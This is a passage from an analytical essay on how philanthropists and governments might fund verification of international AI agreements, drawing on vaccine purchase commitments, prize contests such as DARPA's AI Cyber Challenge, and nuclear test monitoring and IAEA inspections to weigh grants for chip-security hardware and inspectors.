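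Kremer and his co-authors argue that donors had to offer a price firms would accept, which may be well above the cost of production, because children would go without the vaccine if the offer was too low. In their model, a tail price of $2.00 would have been better than $3.50 only if the risk of manufacturers refusing it was below 1.5%. That figure uses WHO's cost-effectiveness threshold, and it rises to 25% with the $150 alternative. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted a lower price, since both stayed when prices fell to $2.90.

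The evidence on the third maker, Serum Institute, supports both sides. Serum joined in 2020 at $2.00 a dose, and Gavi (2020) declared that the scheme had met all its aims. Serum had started its vaccine before the scheme and also had grants from the Gates Foundation, though the prospect of the market may have kept Serum going through years of delay. But Gavi had held back part of the fund to attract a new maker, and Boston Consulting Group says this led Pfizer and GSK to expand more cautiously, which contributed to the shortages.

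The objection is right about research and partly right about profits. The scheme probably led vaccine makers to build more factories, and to build them sooner. The lesson for verification is to check what stage a technology has reached before promising to buy it. Engineers could build secure location servers now, so a commitment to buy them would mostly pay for production. Tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips still need research, which a commitment would have to pay for, and the vaccine scheme provides no evidence that a commitment can do that.

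### What a commitment for verification would need

The vaccine scheme relied on three things that AI verification mostly lacks:

| | Pneumococcal vaccine | Verification equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Gavi and 73 countries, which had a budget for vaccines | No government has promised to buy |
| Specification | Strains the vaccine must cover, and how makers package it | Resistance to an attacker who can adapt |
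| Judge | An Independent Assessment Committee | Someone whom rival states both trust |

The lack of a buyer is the most serious problem, because the donors' fund only topped up other people's spending. A foundation that copied the scheme with $20 million would need governments to add more than $90 million. It could instead promise to be a small-scale buyer itself, for example by agreeing to buy 500 sealed power sensors at $10,000 each for use in trial data centres. A firm could recover its costs from that $5 million order even if no state signed an agreement, and inspectors could practise with the sensors.

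The foundation would have to make the promise believable. The vaccine donors signed legally binding pledges, and the World Bank managed the fund. A smaller funder could put the money in an account that a third party controls, with written conditions for releasing it. If nobody delivered a sensor for four years, the funder would still have the money but couldn't have used it for other grants during that time.

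A commitment also needs protection against a product that meets the specification but is useless in practice. In the vaccine scheme, countries paid a small part of the price so that they wouldn't order a vaccine they didn't want. A verification funder could ask a government or data centre operator to pay 5% of the price of each device. If nobody will pay even that, the specification probably describes the wrong product.

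### Can anyone specify "secure against a state"?

Laboratories can measure whether a vaccine produces antibodies against the required strains, but the security of a verification device is harder to specify because an attacker can read the specification and look for whatever it leaves out. A test can show only that particular testers, with the resources they had, failed to break the device.

The funder can define the condition for payment precisely. For example, it might promise to pay if three named teams, each with $2 million, six months, 50 devices and the full design, all fail to extract a signing key without leaving evidence that inspectors can find. Any competent judge could apply this rule. But a state might spend $200 million and bribe someone at the factory, so passing the test shows only that a device can withstand a much cheaper attack.

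A design that passes such a test may still be insecure, especially if most designs are. Suppose one in five designs is secure against a state, and the test passes all of those but also 20% of the insecure ones. Of 100 designs, 20 secure ones and 16 insecure ones would pass, so a passing design would have a 56% chance of being secure. A better test that passed only 5% of the insecure designs would raise this to 83%. Spending money on better attackers may therefore improve the results more than offering developers a larger reward.

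A vaguer rule would cover more attacks, but it would bring back the hold-up problem. If a company knows that the judges can reject its device as "not secure enough" after it has spent $10 million on it, the company will discount the promise or ignore it. It will discount the promise more if the judges include officials from a state that would prefer not to be inspected.

One compromise is to pay half the money when the device passes the test and the rest over five years, as long as nobody demonstrates a break. This gives the maker a reason to fix problems and to worry about attacks the test did not cover, but it does not help against a state that finds a break and keeps it secret.

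A funder can probably specify security well enough for a single component, such as a sensor or an enclosure, if it states the attacker's budget and access. A whole verification system can fail in too many ways to specify, including through dishonest inspectors and hidden data centres. Companies will also lobby over the specification, and Kremer and his co-authors warn that firms push for wording that fits their own products and excludes their rivals'. A chip maker, for example, would have good reason to argue for a standard that its current chips meet.

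### Two kinds of prize

IFP's 2026 report recommends that its proposed consortium use philanthropic money to run two kinds of prize competition. A 2010 US law already lets federal agencies create such competitions and lets non-profits fund and run them.

The first kind is small and quick to launch. The organisers publish a well-defined problem and pay whoever solves it, without choosing participants or lending them equipment. IFP suggests two problems. One is to work out from readings such as power use and temperature whether a data centre is training a model or running a finished one. Early evidence suggests this may be easy when nobody is hiding anything, so IFP wants to reward methods that still work when the operator interferes. The other is to make cryptographic proofs about AI workloads much faster.

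IFP's precedent for the second problem is ZPrize, a set of industry-funded competitions that paid more than $4 million for speeding up zero-knowledge cryptography. Average gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category reached 150 times. Since industry already pays for faster proofs, a philanthropic prize would add more if it rewarded only faster proofs that also keep a large model's weights secret.

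The second kind is a contest in which teams try to cheat one another:

1. AI companies and governments suggest agreements that they might one day want to verify.
2. Teams, which could include companies and national AI institutes, propose verification systems. Judges look for flaws on paper and choose the best.
3. Each chosen team gets a research budget and a small cluster of AI chips, which it fully controls and uses for real AI work.
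4. The teams sign mock agreements, such as a promise to run finished models but not to train new ones.
5. A team wins money if it breaks an agreement without being caught, or if it proves that another team broke one.

This partly solves the specification problem. Nobody has to define security in advance, because the participants keep looking for gaps in the rules. The results would also show how hard cheating is. If teams with $1 million budgets break the "no training" agreement in nine rounds out of ten, states shouldn't rely on those devices yet.

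IFP concedes that no mock contest could match what a leading state would do to evade a real agreement. It says the contest is better than developing devices without any attackers, but still wants intelligence agencies to test the devices. The judges' review on paper also matters because contestants are unlikely to blackmail an employee or plant a hidden circuit at the factory.

The incentives also need careful design. Two teams could secretly agree that one will cheat and the other will expose it, and then split the reward. A national institute that discovers an excellent attack may prefer to keep it for its own government. Because the prizes encourage cheating, a detector that raises many false alarms could do well in the contest. Under a real agreement, where violations might be rare, the same detector would mostly produce false accusations between states. Fining teams for wrong accusations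 would help discourage such detectors.

The contest would be expensive. IFP estimates that one advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and that an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP hopes companies will donate the chips.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's two-year AI Cyber Challenge is a recent example of a well-run technical prize. Teams had to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help, and DARPA set aside $29.5 million in prizes. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 42 teams competed in the 2024 semi-final, and seven went on to the final in August 2025.

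The organisers planted flaws in real software, so they knew most of the right answers and could score entries with a published algorithm. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, explains that teams earned points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and repairing it, with credit for speed and accuracy. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

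| | Semi-final, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real, unplanned flaws found | 1 | 18 |

An average task cost about $152. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, and all seven finalists had to release their systems as open source.

Much of the money was push funding. NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* reports that Trail of Bits received $2 million as a finalist to improve its system. At $2 million each, funding for the seven finalists comes to $14 million, compared with $8.5 million for the winners. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in model credits. A small team could therefore keep working without risking its own savings on winning first place.

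The contest seems to have changed what some researchers worked on. Taesoo Kim, a professor on the winning team, told Georgia Tech (2025) that its members had started as "AI skeptics" and now believed in using language models for security. This is one winner's recollection, but a prize for existing work would not have produced the change he describes.

The contest's contribution to the improvement between the two rounds is less clear, because the language models that the teams used also got better during that year. By 2026, according to IFP, Anthropic and OpenAI had their own programmes for finding and repairing software flaws with AI. Without DARPA, defenders would probably have had similar tools within a year or two, though companies might not have released them as open source.

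A verification contest would be harder to score than DARPA's because the organisers of a mock treaty can't list every way to cheat, whereas DARPA could count planted flaws. They could still plant some violations, such as a secret training run on 5% of a cluster, and measure how many each system detects. This would give a fair comparison between teams, alongside the prizes for new ways of cheating.

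### When a prize draws new effort

A prize can attract far more research spending than it pays out, because the losing teams also spend money on research. Suppose a $4 million prize attracts ten teams that spend $1 million each. If none of them would have done the work otherwise, the additionality ratio A is 10/4, or 2.5. If eight would have done the same work anyway, the prize has added only $2 million of research, and A is 0.5.

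The higher figure can be misleading in a small field, since several teams may repeat the same experiments. Ten teams of four could have most of the 50 or so specialists in technical AI verification working on one problem. The contest would be more useful if it attracted people from other fields, such as the security researchers who entered DARPA's challenge. Organisers could reserve some places for teams with no previous verification grants.

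Prizes are most likely to reward existing work when companies are already on course to meet the target. If the time needed to produce a proof halves every year without a prize, a prize for doubling the speed within a year pays for progress that would have happened anyway. An eightfold gain would require three years' progress in one. Before announcing a prize, the funder could test the best existing tools, set the target well beyond the trend, and ask entrants to disclose what they had already built.

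A prize can also fail by attracting nobody. A university group with a 10% chance of winning $2 million has expected winnings of $200,000, which won't cover a year's work by two engineers, and it may not be able to borrow against that chance. A company with a nearly finished product can enter cheaply, so a pure prize tends to favour the work that least needs the money. For protections against hostile states, a funder would do better to pay promising teams partway through, as DARPA has done, and keep pure prizes for problems outsiders can attempt with a laptop and public data.

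## Inspection capacity: nuclear monitoring and its AI counterpart

A prize can fund a better sensor, but inspectors still have to install it, read it and interpret unusual readings. Companies have almost no reason to pay for inspectors. Governments sometimes pay for them, and have done so longest in nuclear arms control.

### Project Vela

In 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating an end to nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to police because they shake the earth much as earthquakes do. Seismologists from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 and 1959 to discuss how small an explosion their instruments could detect, but they could not agree. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, political aims were clearly influencing both superpowers' scientific arguments by 1959.

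That September, the US Department of Defense started a research programme called Project Vela and gave the money to ARPA. The project aimed to detect smaller explosions, tell explosions from earthquakes, and develop techniques for on-site inspection, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

In May 1960, President Eisenhower announced a large expansion of Vela Uniform, the part of Project Vela concerned with underground tests. Spending rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, called it the largest terrestrial science effort then under way in the country. The money paid for basic research, new instruments, prototype stations and test explosions. The National Research Council puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million.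 ARPA's seismic research budgets for 1970 to 1987 total another $262 million, and never fell below $8 million a year. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation.

Almost all of this spending was probably additional. Oil companies also employed seismologists, but they used them to map the rock beneath land they might drill. They had no reason to learn how to tell a distant bomb from an earthquake.

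Vela's effect on treaties is harder to judge. The 1963 test ban covered the atmosphere, space and the oceans but allowed underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The first two Vela satellites, described in DARPA's *Vela*, went into orbit the same year to watch for explosions in the atmosphere. The Seismological Society of America credits DARPA and other defence bodies with developing the technical basis for every US negotiation on a test ban. The society represents the scientists who did the work, but few other organisations could have supplied that expertise.

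Better detection did not quickly lead to a complete ban on nuclear tests. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature only in 1996, 37 years after Vela began, and it has still not entered into force. Monitoring was probably necessary for a ban, but it was not enough.

### The worldwide seismograph network

Vela's most widely used product was a network of 123 seismograph stations around the world. Each had six instruments of the same design and calibrated them every day, so a scientist could compare records from any two stations. No earlier network had allowed this on a large scale.

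The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network was designed to detect nuclear tests, but it also had a very large spillover into science. The National Academies' mid-1970s panel report, *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, describes these benefits. During the 1960s, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located, and the precision of those locations, rose by a factor of three to five. Inconsistencies in the data they used to work out which way a fault had moved fell from about 20% to less than 1%. This evidence played a key part in establishing plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's surface consists of moving plates.

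By 1967, Vela had put about $9 million into the network. US institutions had added more than $2.7 million, and foreign scientific organisations perhaps more than $6.5 million. If these contributors would have spent nothing without Vela, the additionality ratio A was about 18.2/9, or 2. The true figure was probably lower, because many host institutions were already interested in seismology and might have bought some instruments anyway.

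The United States presented the network to participating countries as basic science and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose, according to *Seismograph diplomacy*. This secrecy may have made the stations easier to place, but it would be a bad model for AI verification. If a state discovered that a "research" sensor in its data centres was also sending data to a foreign intelligence agency, it would have good reason to reject even sensors whose purpose had been fully disclosed.

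The network almost failed when Vela stopped paying for it, although it cost less than $1 million a year to run. The NSF and other agencies kept it going through what the National Academies panel called a "patchy arrangement". The US Geological Survey asked for money in two successive budgets, but the Department of the Interior rejected the first request and the White House budget office rejected the second. By then, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit. The panel asked for $860,000 a year, less than a tenth of what Vela had spent to set up the network.

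Unstable funding also discouraged researchers. From 1991 to 1996, an Air Force programme gave universities about $3 million a year for research on monitoring. The National Research Council reports that the programme's budget was in doubt every year and that many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

On-site inspection, one of Vela's original goals, later received very little funding. In 1997, the US Department of Energy had $69.6 million for research on monitoring a test ban, of which it allotted $45.1 million to satellites and $0.2 million to on-site inspection. Satellites and seismographs could work without anyone's permission, but inspectors could not visit sites until the treaty was in force.

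### Who pays for nuclear inspectors?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks, known as safeguards, are the closest existing model for an AI inspectorate. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million a year to safeguards, 39% of the agency's regular operating budget.

IAEA's *Safeguards*, an older issue of the agency's magazine, reports about 870 staff in the safeguards department, of whom about 275 regularly inspected sites. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at 350. Most of the staff therefore do other work, such as analysing samples, maintaining equipment and studying satellite images.

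In 2024, the agency carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Dividing the current budget by those numbers gives about €57,000 per check, or €132,000 per site. At the same cost per site, inspecting 100 large data centres would cost about €13 million a year. The comparison is rough because inspectors would examine software rather than sample uranium. Still, it suggests an AI inspectorate would cost little to run compared with the price of the chips.

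The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that the regular budget covers inspections, but new equipment and methods depend heavily on voluntary funding and in-kind contributions from members. It lists support programmes from 23 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and from the European Commission. Seventeen capabilities have top priority for outside support, including a way to track containers of nuclear material without an inspector present. The agency now also invites foundations and companies to contribute.

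Public spending on nuclear inspectors displaces almost no private money. An electricity company needs to know how much uranium it has, but it can't sell other countries a believable assurance that its government is not building a bomb. A private inspection firm would need governments' permission to enter foreign plants, and those governments would be its only likely customers.

### Why governments free-ride on one another

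Governments can still displace each other's spending. Every country is safer if inspectors catch a secret weapons programme, including countries that did not help pay for the inspections. Each government therefore has a reason to free-ride, that is, to let others pay.

Suppose a new detector costs €10 million and would be worth €8 million to one large country and €3 million to each of 20 smaller ones. It would be worth €68 million in all, but no country would buy it alone. If a foundation offers €5 million on condition that governments supply the rest, the large country has a reason to pay the other €5 million, and A is 2. But if the detector were worth €12 million to the large country, that country would have bought it anyway. The same offer would then only save the country €5 million, and A would be 0.

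The IAEA limits free-riding by charging every member a set share of the regular budget, but this works only if members pay. In May 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) expressed strong concern that €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of the dues for 2025. Some members may have fallen behind because of budget problems or political disputes at home, so free-riding may be only part of the explanation.

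The IAEA proposed a budget for 2026 and 2027 that would rise with prices, but members agreed to no increase, which cut €51 million from the proposal. Voluntary contributions across the whole agency fell by €31.9 million, or 11%, in 2024, according to its accounts.

Free-riding might be less of a problem in AI, at least at first. If an agreement mainly concerned the United States and China, each would gain enough from checking the other to have reason to pay for the work itself. Baker and colleagues expect that a third country with weak intelligence services might trust the two powers to watch each other. That would save the third country money, but nobody would be paying for inspectors independent of both powers. A foundation would probably add more by funding neutral inspectors than by funding American ones.

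### Checks that rely on people

Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people:

- **Whistleblower programmes.** Employees could confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, so that they would recognise a lie. They would also meet the verifier regularly in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence them. The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.
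- **Interviews.** Staff who have agreed to lie may contradict one another or give something away. To protect secrets, both sides would agree on a narrow set of questions in advance. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.
- **National intelligence.** Spies, intercepted messages and hacking can reveal violations without the other state's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

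Baker and colleagues think these checks need relatively little preparation because they require no new hardware or complex protocols, and inspectors and regulators already use all three. The checks also make use of the large number of people who work on advanced AI. Published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres.

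The same people could expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. One interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because such a change needs several approvals.

Keeping the group small is the obvious countermeasure. The formula for finding altered chips in a sample also gives the chance that at least one person reveals a violation, if each decides independently. With hypothetical figures:

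| People who know | Chance that each reveals it | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 1% | 94% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 20, with a good whistleblower programme | 3% | 46% |
| 20, chosen for their loyalty | 0.1% | 2% |

A whistleblower programme matters most in the middle rows of the table. It adds little when hundreds of people know, and may achieve almost nothing against a small, loyal team.

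Automation could make small teams more common. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation of AI research by 2028. A state might then need only a few people to train a forbidden model, though it would still need others to build and run the data centre. Checks that rely on staff may therefore be most useful in the next few years.

The readiness of interviews also weakens the case for funding them early. If a government could set them up within a few months of an agreement, a grant today would save little time. But trust takes longer to build, because an engineer who risks prison will want to know that the programme has protected people before. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would strengthen protections for employees who report dangers to public safety or national security. Foundations could pay lawyers to work out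 how similar protection might operate across borders, which would cost far less than developing a new device.

### Physical access as a substitute for technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. In their clearest example, locating chips, a state would declare its AI data centres and keep a register of the chips in each. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample of chips against the register, and install cameras to make sure nobody moved the chips.

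Inspectors would not need to find every chip because, as with altered chips, a random sample of about 300 would probably reveal if 1% were missing. Checking the sample would take about ten hours at two minutes per chip. Chips already in use would be harder to account for, since there are millions of them and nobody has tracked them centrally. New ones are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

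Scher and Thiergart apply the same idea to training. Chips that answer written questions need to send out far less data than chips training a large model together. A data centre could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring by examining the cables and watching them on camera, without reading any code. The method would hamper services that send images or video, and it might stop working if developers found ways to train models with less communication between chips.

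The more a verifier wants to know, the more access it needs:

| Question | What inspectors would do | What the state would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Count a sample and install cameras | The location and size of its data centres |
| Could they join a large training run? | Examine the network and keep watching it | The layout of its equipment |
| Is a chip running what the state declared? | Read the code once while measuring power use, then monitor only the power | Some of its code, temporarily |
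| Did a past training run happen as declared? | Repeat parts of it in a data centre both sides trust | Code, data and the model itself, if security fails |

Access is harder to arrange in the last two rows. Scher and Thiergart write that in some possible futures, a government would consider its models and code as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information human auditors receive, and mention physically isolating auditors who volunteer for it, though few people would volunteer to be isolated for long.

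Access also depends on political will, which grants can't create. Scher and Thiergart assume that the major powers want to cooperate about as strongly as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They estimate that inspectors could start counting chips within a year, but that secure checks using the chips themselves would take at least two years. Nvidia's location software arrived sooner, but it wasn't designed to withstand a hostile state.

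IFP draws the opposite lesson from the same facts. It fears that an agreement made today would depend on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, so it recommends developing technology that would make such intrusion unnecessary. Both arguments are reasonable because they apply to different timescales. If governments wanted an agreement next year, inspectors would be the only option for many checks. If they had five years, better technology could reduce what inspectors needed to see, which might persuade more governments to let them in.

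### What governments and companies fund in 2026

IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, or about $457,000 per person including equipment. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and Britain started what is now its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. Both sums were for setting up new organisations, so they are a poor guide to either body's budget today.

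Only a small part of such budgets would pay for inspection capacity. Both institutes mainly test AI models, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. The closest IFP's plan comes to inspection is its proposal to place CAISI staff inside AI companies, where they would learn about major research projects and models used only internally. The staff would gain experience that inspectors need, but they would be US officials working with US companies, and catching a company that is trying to deceive them takes different skills.

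Inspectors and engineers also need hardware to practise on. IFP estimates that a full rack of advanced AI servers costs over $3 million, so the entire $4.1 million 2024 grant round for flexHEGs would have bought one. IFP's proposed consortium would arrange shared test clusters, where researchers could open the machines, tamper with them and try to break the monitoring devices.

After that, IFP wants a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify. Devices that work well individually in a laboratory may still interfere with each other, slow the chips down or leave gaps between them. The data centre would show whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost, and intelligence agencies would look for ways to cheat. IFP expects to need a series of pilots first. Even a ten-rack pilot would need more than $30 million of equipment, so donations from chip makers matter a great deal to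 the plan.

In October 2026, Nvidia pledged to donate $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, to AI safety research in Britain, in computing time rather than cash (Dina 2026, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*). Nvidia's cloud partners will provide the computing time in Britain, on Nvidia chips. When Nvidia announced the pledge, it had not chosen the providers or settled the commercial terms.

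The pledge covers secure AI agents, the security of open models and ways to reduce threats. Most of the computing time will go to the wider British safety community, with a share for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. Some of it might help verification researchers, such as those studying how to repeat part of a training run. But people who rent computing time can't drill into the server or attach a tap to its cables. Nvidia could do more for inspection by giving a few researchers racks they are free to take apart.

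### Is it true that nobody else funds inspection?

Advocates of spending on inspection capacity can fairly say that private money is scarce, but the claim that nobody else pays is too broad. The table gives a rough judgement of each part:

| Part of inspection capacity | Who already pays | Likely effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on foreign data centres | Governments, for their own reasons | Almost none |
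| Security audits of data centres | AI companies and cloud firms | Might displace private money |
| Cloud computing for safety research | Nvidia, if its pledge goes ahead, and governments | Might duplicate the pledge |
| Test clusters that researchers can open | Almost nobody | Adds its full amount, unless chip makers would have donated the equipment |
| Neutral inspectors and interviewers | Almost nobody | Adds its full amount until governments take over |

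Companies already pay auditors to check who can enter a data centre, whether the equipment matches the inventory and whether anyone has changed the software. An AI inspector would need many of the same skills. A funder could teach experienced auditors how states cheat, which should be cheaper and quicker than training inspectors from scratch. The loss to commercial work would matter little, because security auditing is a much larger field than AI verification.

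For neutral inspectors, what a foundation adds is mainly time, since governments that sign an agreement would have to pay for them anyway.

### Would trained inspectors stand idle?

Funding inspection research early to save time later is worthwhile only if an agreement follows. Critics can point to Vela, which began work on inspection techniques in 1959 for a comprehensive test ban. That ban is still not in force, so someone trained only to inspect test sites could have spent a whole career without making an official visit.

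The cost of waiting depends on how long the skills take to build. Suppose a team of 20 inspectors costs $5 million a year and needs three years to become fully competent. A funder can start now or wait until governments sign an agreement:

| When governments sign | Extra cost of starting now | Time gained | Cost per year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | $10 million | 2 years | $5 million |
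| In 4 years | $20 million | 3 years | $6.7 million |
| In 10 years | $50 million | 3 years | $16.7 million |
| Never | $5 million a year | None | – |

These costs are modest if an agreement comes within a few years. If a treaty restrains dangerous AI development, each year of earlier enforcement could easily be worth more than $7 million. The case for this spending weakens the longer an agreement takes, because more of the money goes to retaining staff who have nothing to inspect.

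Three years is an assumption, and the right figure varies by task. An engineer could probably learn to count chips and check serial numbers in weeks. It would take much longer to learn to recognise a sealed server that someone has opened and closed again, or a hidden network connection, and inspectors would need to keep practising. It makes sense to train inspectors for these harder tasks early and recruit those for the simpler tasks when governments need them.

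Prepared inspectors might also make an agreement more likely. IFP argues from the history of nuclear arms control that states often need to be able to verify an agreement before they will enter into it. The 1963 treaty fits that argument, since it banned the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The comprehensive ban counts against it, because politics delayed that ban for decades while detection improved. A funder should therefore treat any effect on the chance of a treaty as a possible bonus.

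An existing inspectorate can cope with losing a chance to inspect better than a new one could. In June 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the IAEA had been unable to draw any conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared at several sites. That month, the IAEA's director general said the agency was ready to support an eventual agreement with Iran (IAEA, 2026). The agency can keep that promise because its staff have more than 1,300 other sites on which to use their skills. An AI inspectorate with only one agreement to police would have no other work for its staff.

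Vela's seismologists had useful work between treaties too, because the stations that detected nuclear tests also recorded earthquakes. AI inspectors could do paid security audits between agreements. If the 20 people in the example spent half their time on audits, the cost of keeping the team would fall to about $2.5 million a year, and they would see real data centres as well as mock ones. They would also come to depend on the companies they audit, and a foreign government might doubt their independence. The funder could reduce that problem by recruiting from several countries, publishing who pays for the audits, and barring inspectors from verifying their recent clients' compliance with an agreement.

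## Dividing one budget among the three uses

In the earlier comparison of two grants, the better choice depended on whether an agreement needed both tools or only one. The same is true when a funder divides a budget among commercial tools, protections against hostile states and inspection.

### Weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of such a good isn't always the sum of what everyone contributes. It may equal the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the largest (a best-shot good). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with a city's defences. If one wall surrounds the city, its safety depends on the wall's lowest point, because attackers will cross there. If the city has several walls and needs only one to hold, its safety depends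 on the highest wall.

Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each resident builds the dyke along their own shore, and the sea floods everyone through the lowest stretch. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a resident could build a dyke around their own plot instead. On a square island split evenly between two people, each would need a dyke three side-lengths long rather than two, so protection would cost 50% more but no longer depend on the neighbour. A verifier who demands more access to make up for missing technology does something similar. Before treating a part as indispensable, a funder should ask how difficult or expensive it would be to do without it.

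The distinction also affects how other funders behave. Theory predicts the least free-riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods, and experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this. In Varian's model, two contributors to a weakest-link good match each other's effort, up to the most that the less interested one will accept. Both may also contribute nothing, but not if one visibly goes first. A foundation that commits money early to tamper-proof enclosures might therefore draw in a government that is paying for inspectors. With a best-shot good, only the contributor with the most to gain relative to its costs contributes, so a grant for a commercial tool may just let the company stop paying for it.

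### One grant, three uses

In a hypothetical example, commercial tools have an 80% chance of being ready when states want an agreement, protections against hostile states have a 10% chance, and inspection has a 20% chance. One grant can raise the first to 85%, the second to 20%, or the third to 35%. Each succeeds or fails independently of the others.

If states need all three, the chance of success without a grant is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.016. If any one is enough, it is 1 − (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.856.

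| Grant goes to | Chance that it is ready | Success if states need all three | Success if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.016 | 0.856 |
| Commercial tools | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.017 | **0.892** |
| Protections | 0.10 → 0.20 | **0.032** | 0.872 |
| Inspection | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.028 | 0.883 |

When states need all three, the best grant is the one for protections, because it doubles their chance of success, the largest proportional increase of any grant. When any one is enough, the grant for commercial tools is best, because it cuts their chance of failure by the largest fraction, a quarter (from 20% to 15%).

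Small changes in the estimated chances would erase protections' lead over inspection. If the grant raised protections' chance only to 17.5%, the two would tie. If their chance started at 15% and rose to 25%, inspection would come first. Nobody can estimate such chances to within five percentage points.

A funder may also be unsure whether states need all three or only one. Protections add 1.6 percentage points in either case, while the gains from the other two vary greatly. If success is worth the same in both cases, commercial tools are the best choice when the funder thinks the probability that states need all three is below 45%. Inspection is best between 45% and 73%, and protections are best above 73%.

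With a larger budget, the funder has to allow for diminishing returns. Suppose a second grant raises the probability of success only from 85% to 88% for commercial tools, from 20% to 27% for protections, and from 35% to 45% for inspection. A funder with four grants should then make two for inspection, whether states need all three uses or only one. If they need all three, the other two grants should go to protections, and the four together raise the probability of overall success from 0.016 to 0.097. If any one is enough, the other two should go to commercial tools, and the four together raise it from 0.856 to 0.941.

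The least realistic assumption is that the three uses are independent, because all three would benefit from better relations between the United States and China and suffer from a collapse. This correlation raises the chance of having all three and lowers the chance of having at least one, so the values in the two columns are probably closer together than the table shows.

### Which picture fits AI verification?

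The six layers can partly replace one another, but each is only about as strong as its weakest part, and a single layer can involve more than one of the three uses of a grant. For example, the layer that relies on security features in AI chips needs secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. Chip makers already build this feature into commercial chips. Tampering with it must at least leave traces, and unless the chip is fully tamper-proof, inspectors have to check random samples of chips for those traces. Secure boot is therefore essential, while better protections and more inspection can partly replace each other.

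Using the same illustrative chances, the table covers this case and three other mixed ones:

| What the agreement needs | No grant | Commercial tools | Protections | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial tools, plus either of the others | 22.4% | 23.8% | 28.8% | **33.2%** |
| Inspection alone, or both technologies together | 26.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% | **40.2%** |
| Inspection, plus either technology | 16.4% | 17.3% | 16.8% | **28.7%** |
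| Protections, plus either of the others | 8.4% | 8.8% | **16.8%** | 8.7% |

Inspection ranks first in three of the four cases, partly because the example assumes that a grant helps it most, by 15 percentage points. If the gain were only five points, protections would rank first in the top two rows and inspection would stay first only in the third.

The right row depends on the agreement. If states only want to count chips, inspectors could probably manage alone, as in the second row. A government checking its own companies is closer to the third row, because it has legal access and faces a weaker opponent. If rival states want to limit what each other's chips compute, protections would be hard to omit, which points to the last row or to needing all three.

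States can also shorten the list of essential parts by choosing a narrower agreement. Baker and colleagues note that a state could skip some checks if it only wanted to prove something positive about how it used its chips. For example, a developer that wants to show a particular model passed a safety test doesn't have to prove that it has no hidden data centres. A grant that helps negotiators find useful agreements of this kind could be worth more than one that makes a difficult component slightly more likely to work.

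### An agreement in two years or in ten

Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time until they make up most of the chips in use. Chips that can run finished models but can't practically train new ones would take at least two years to develop and test, and longer to mass-produce.

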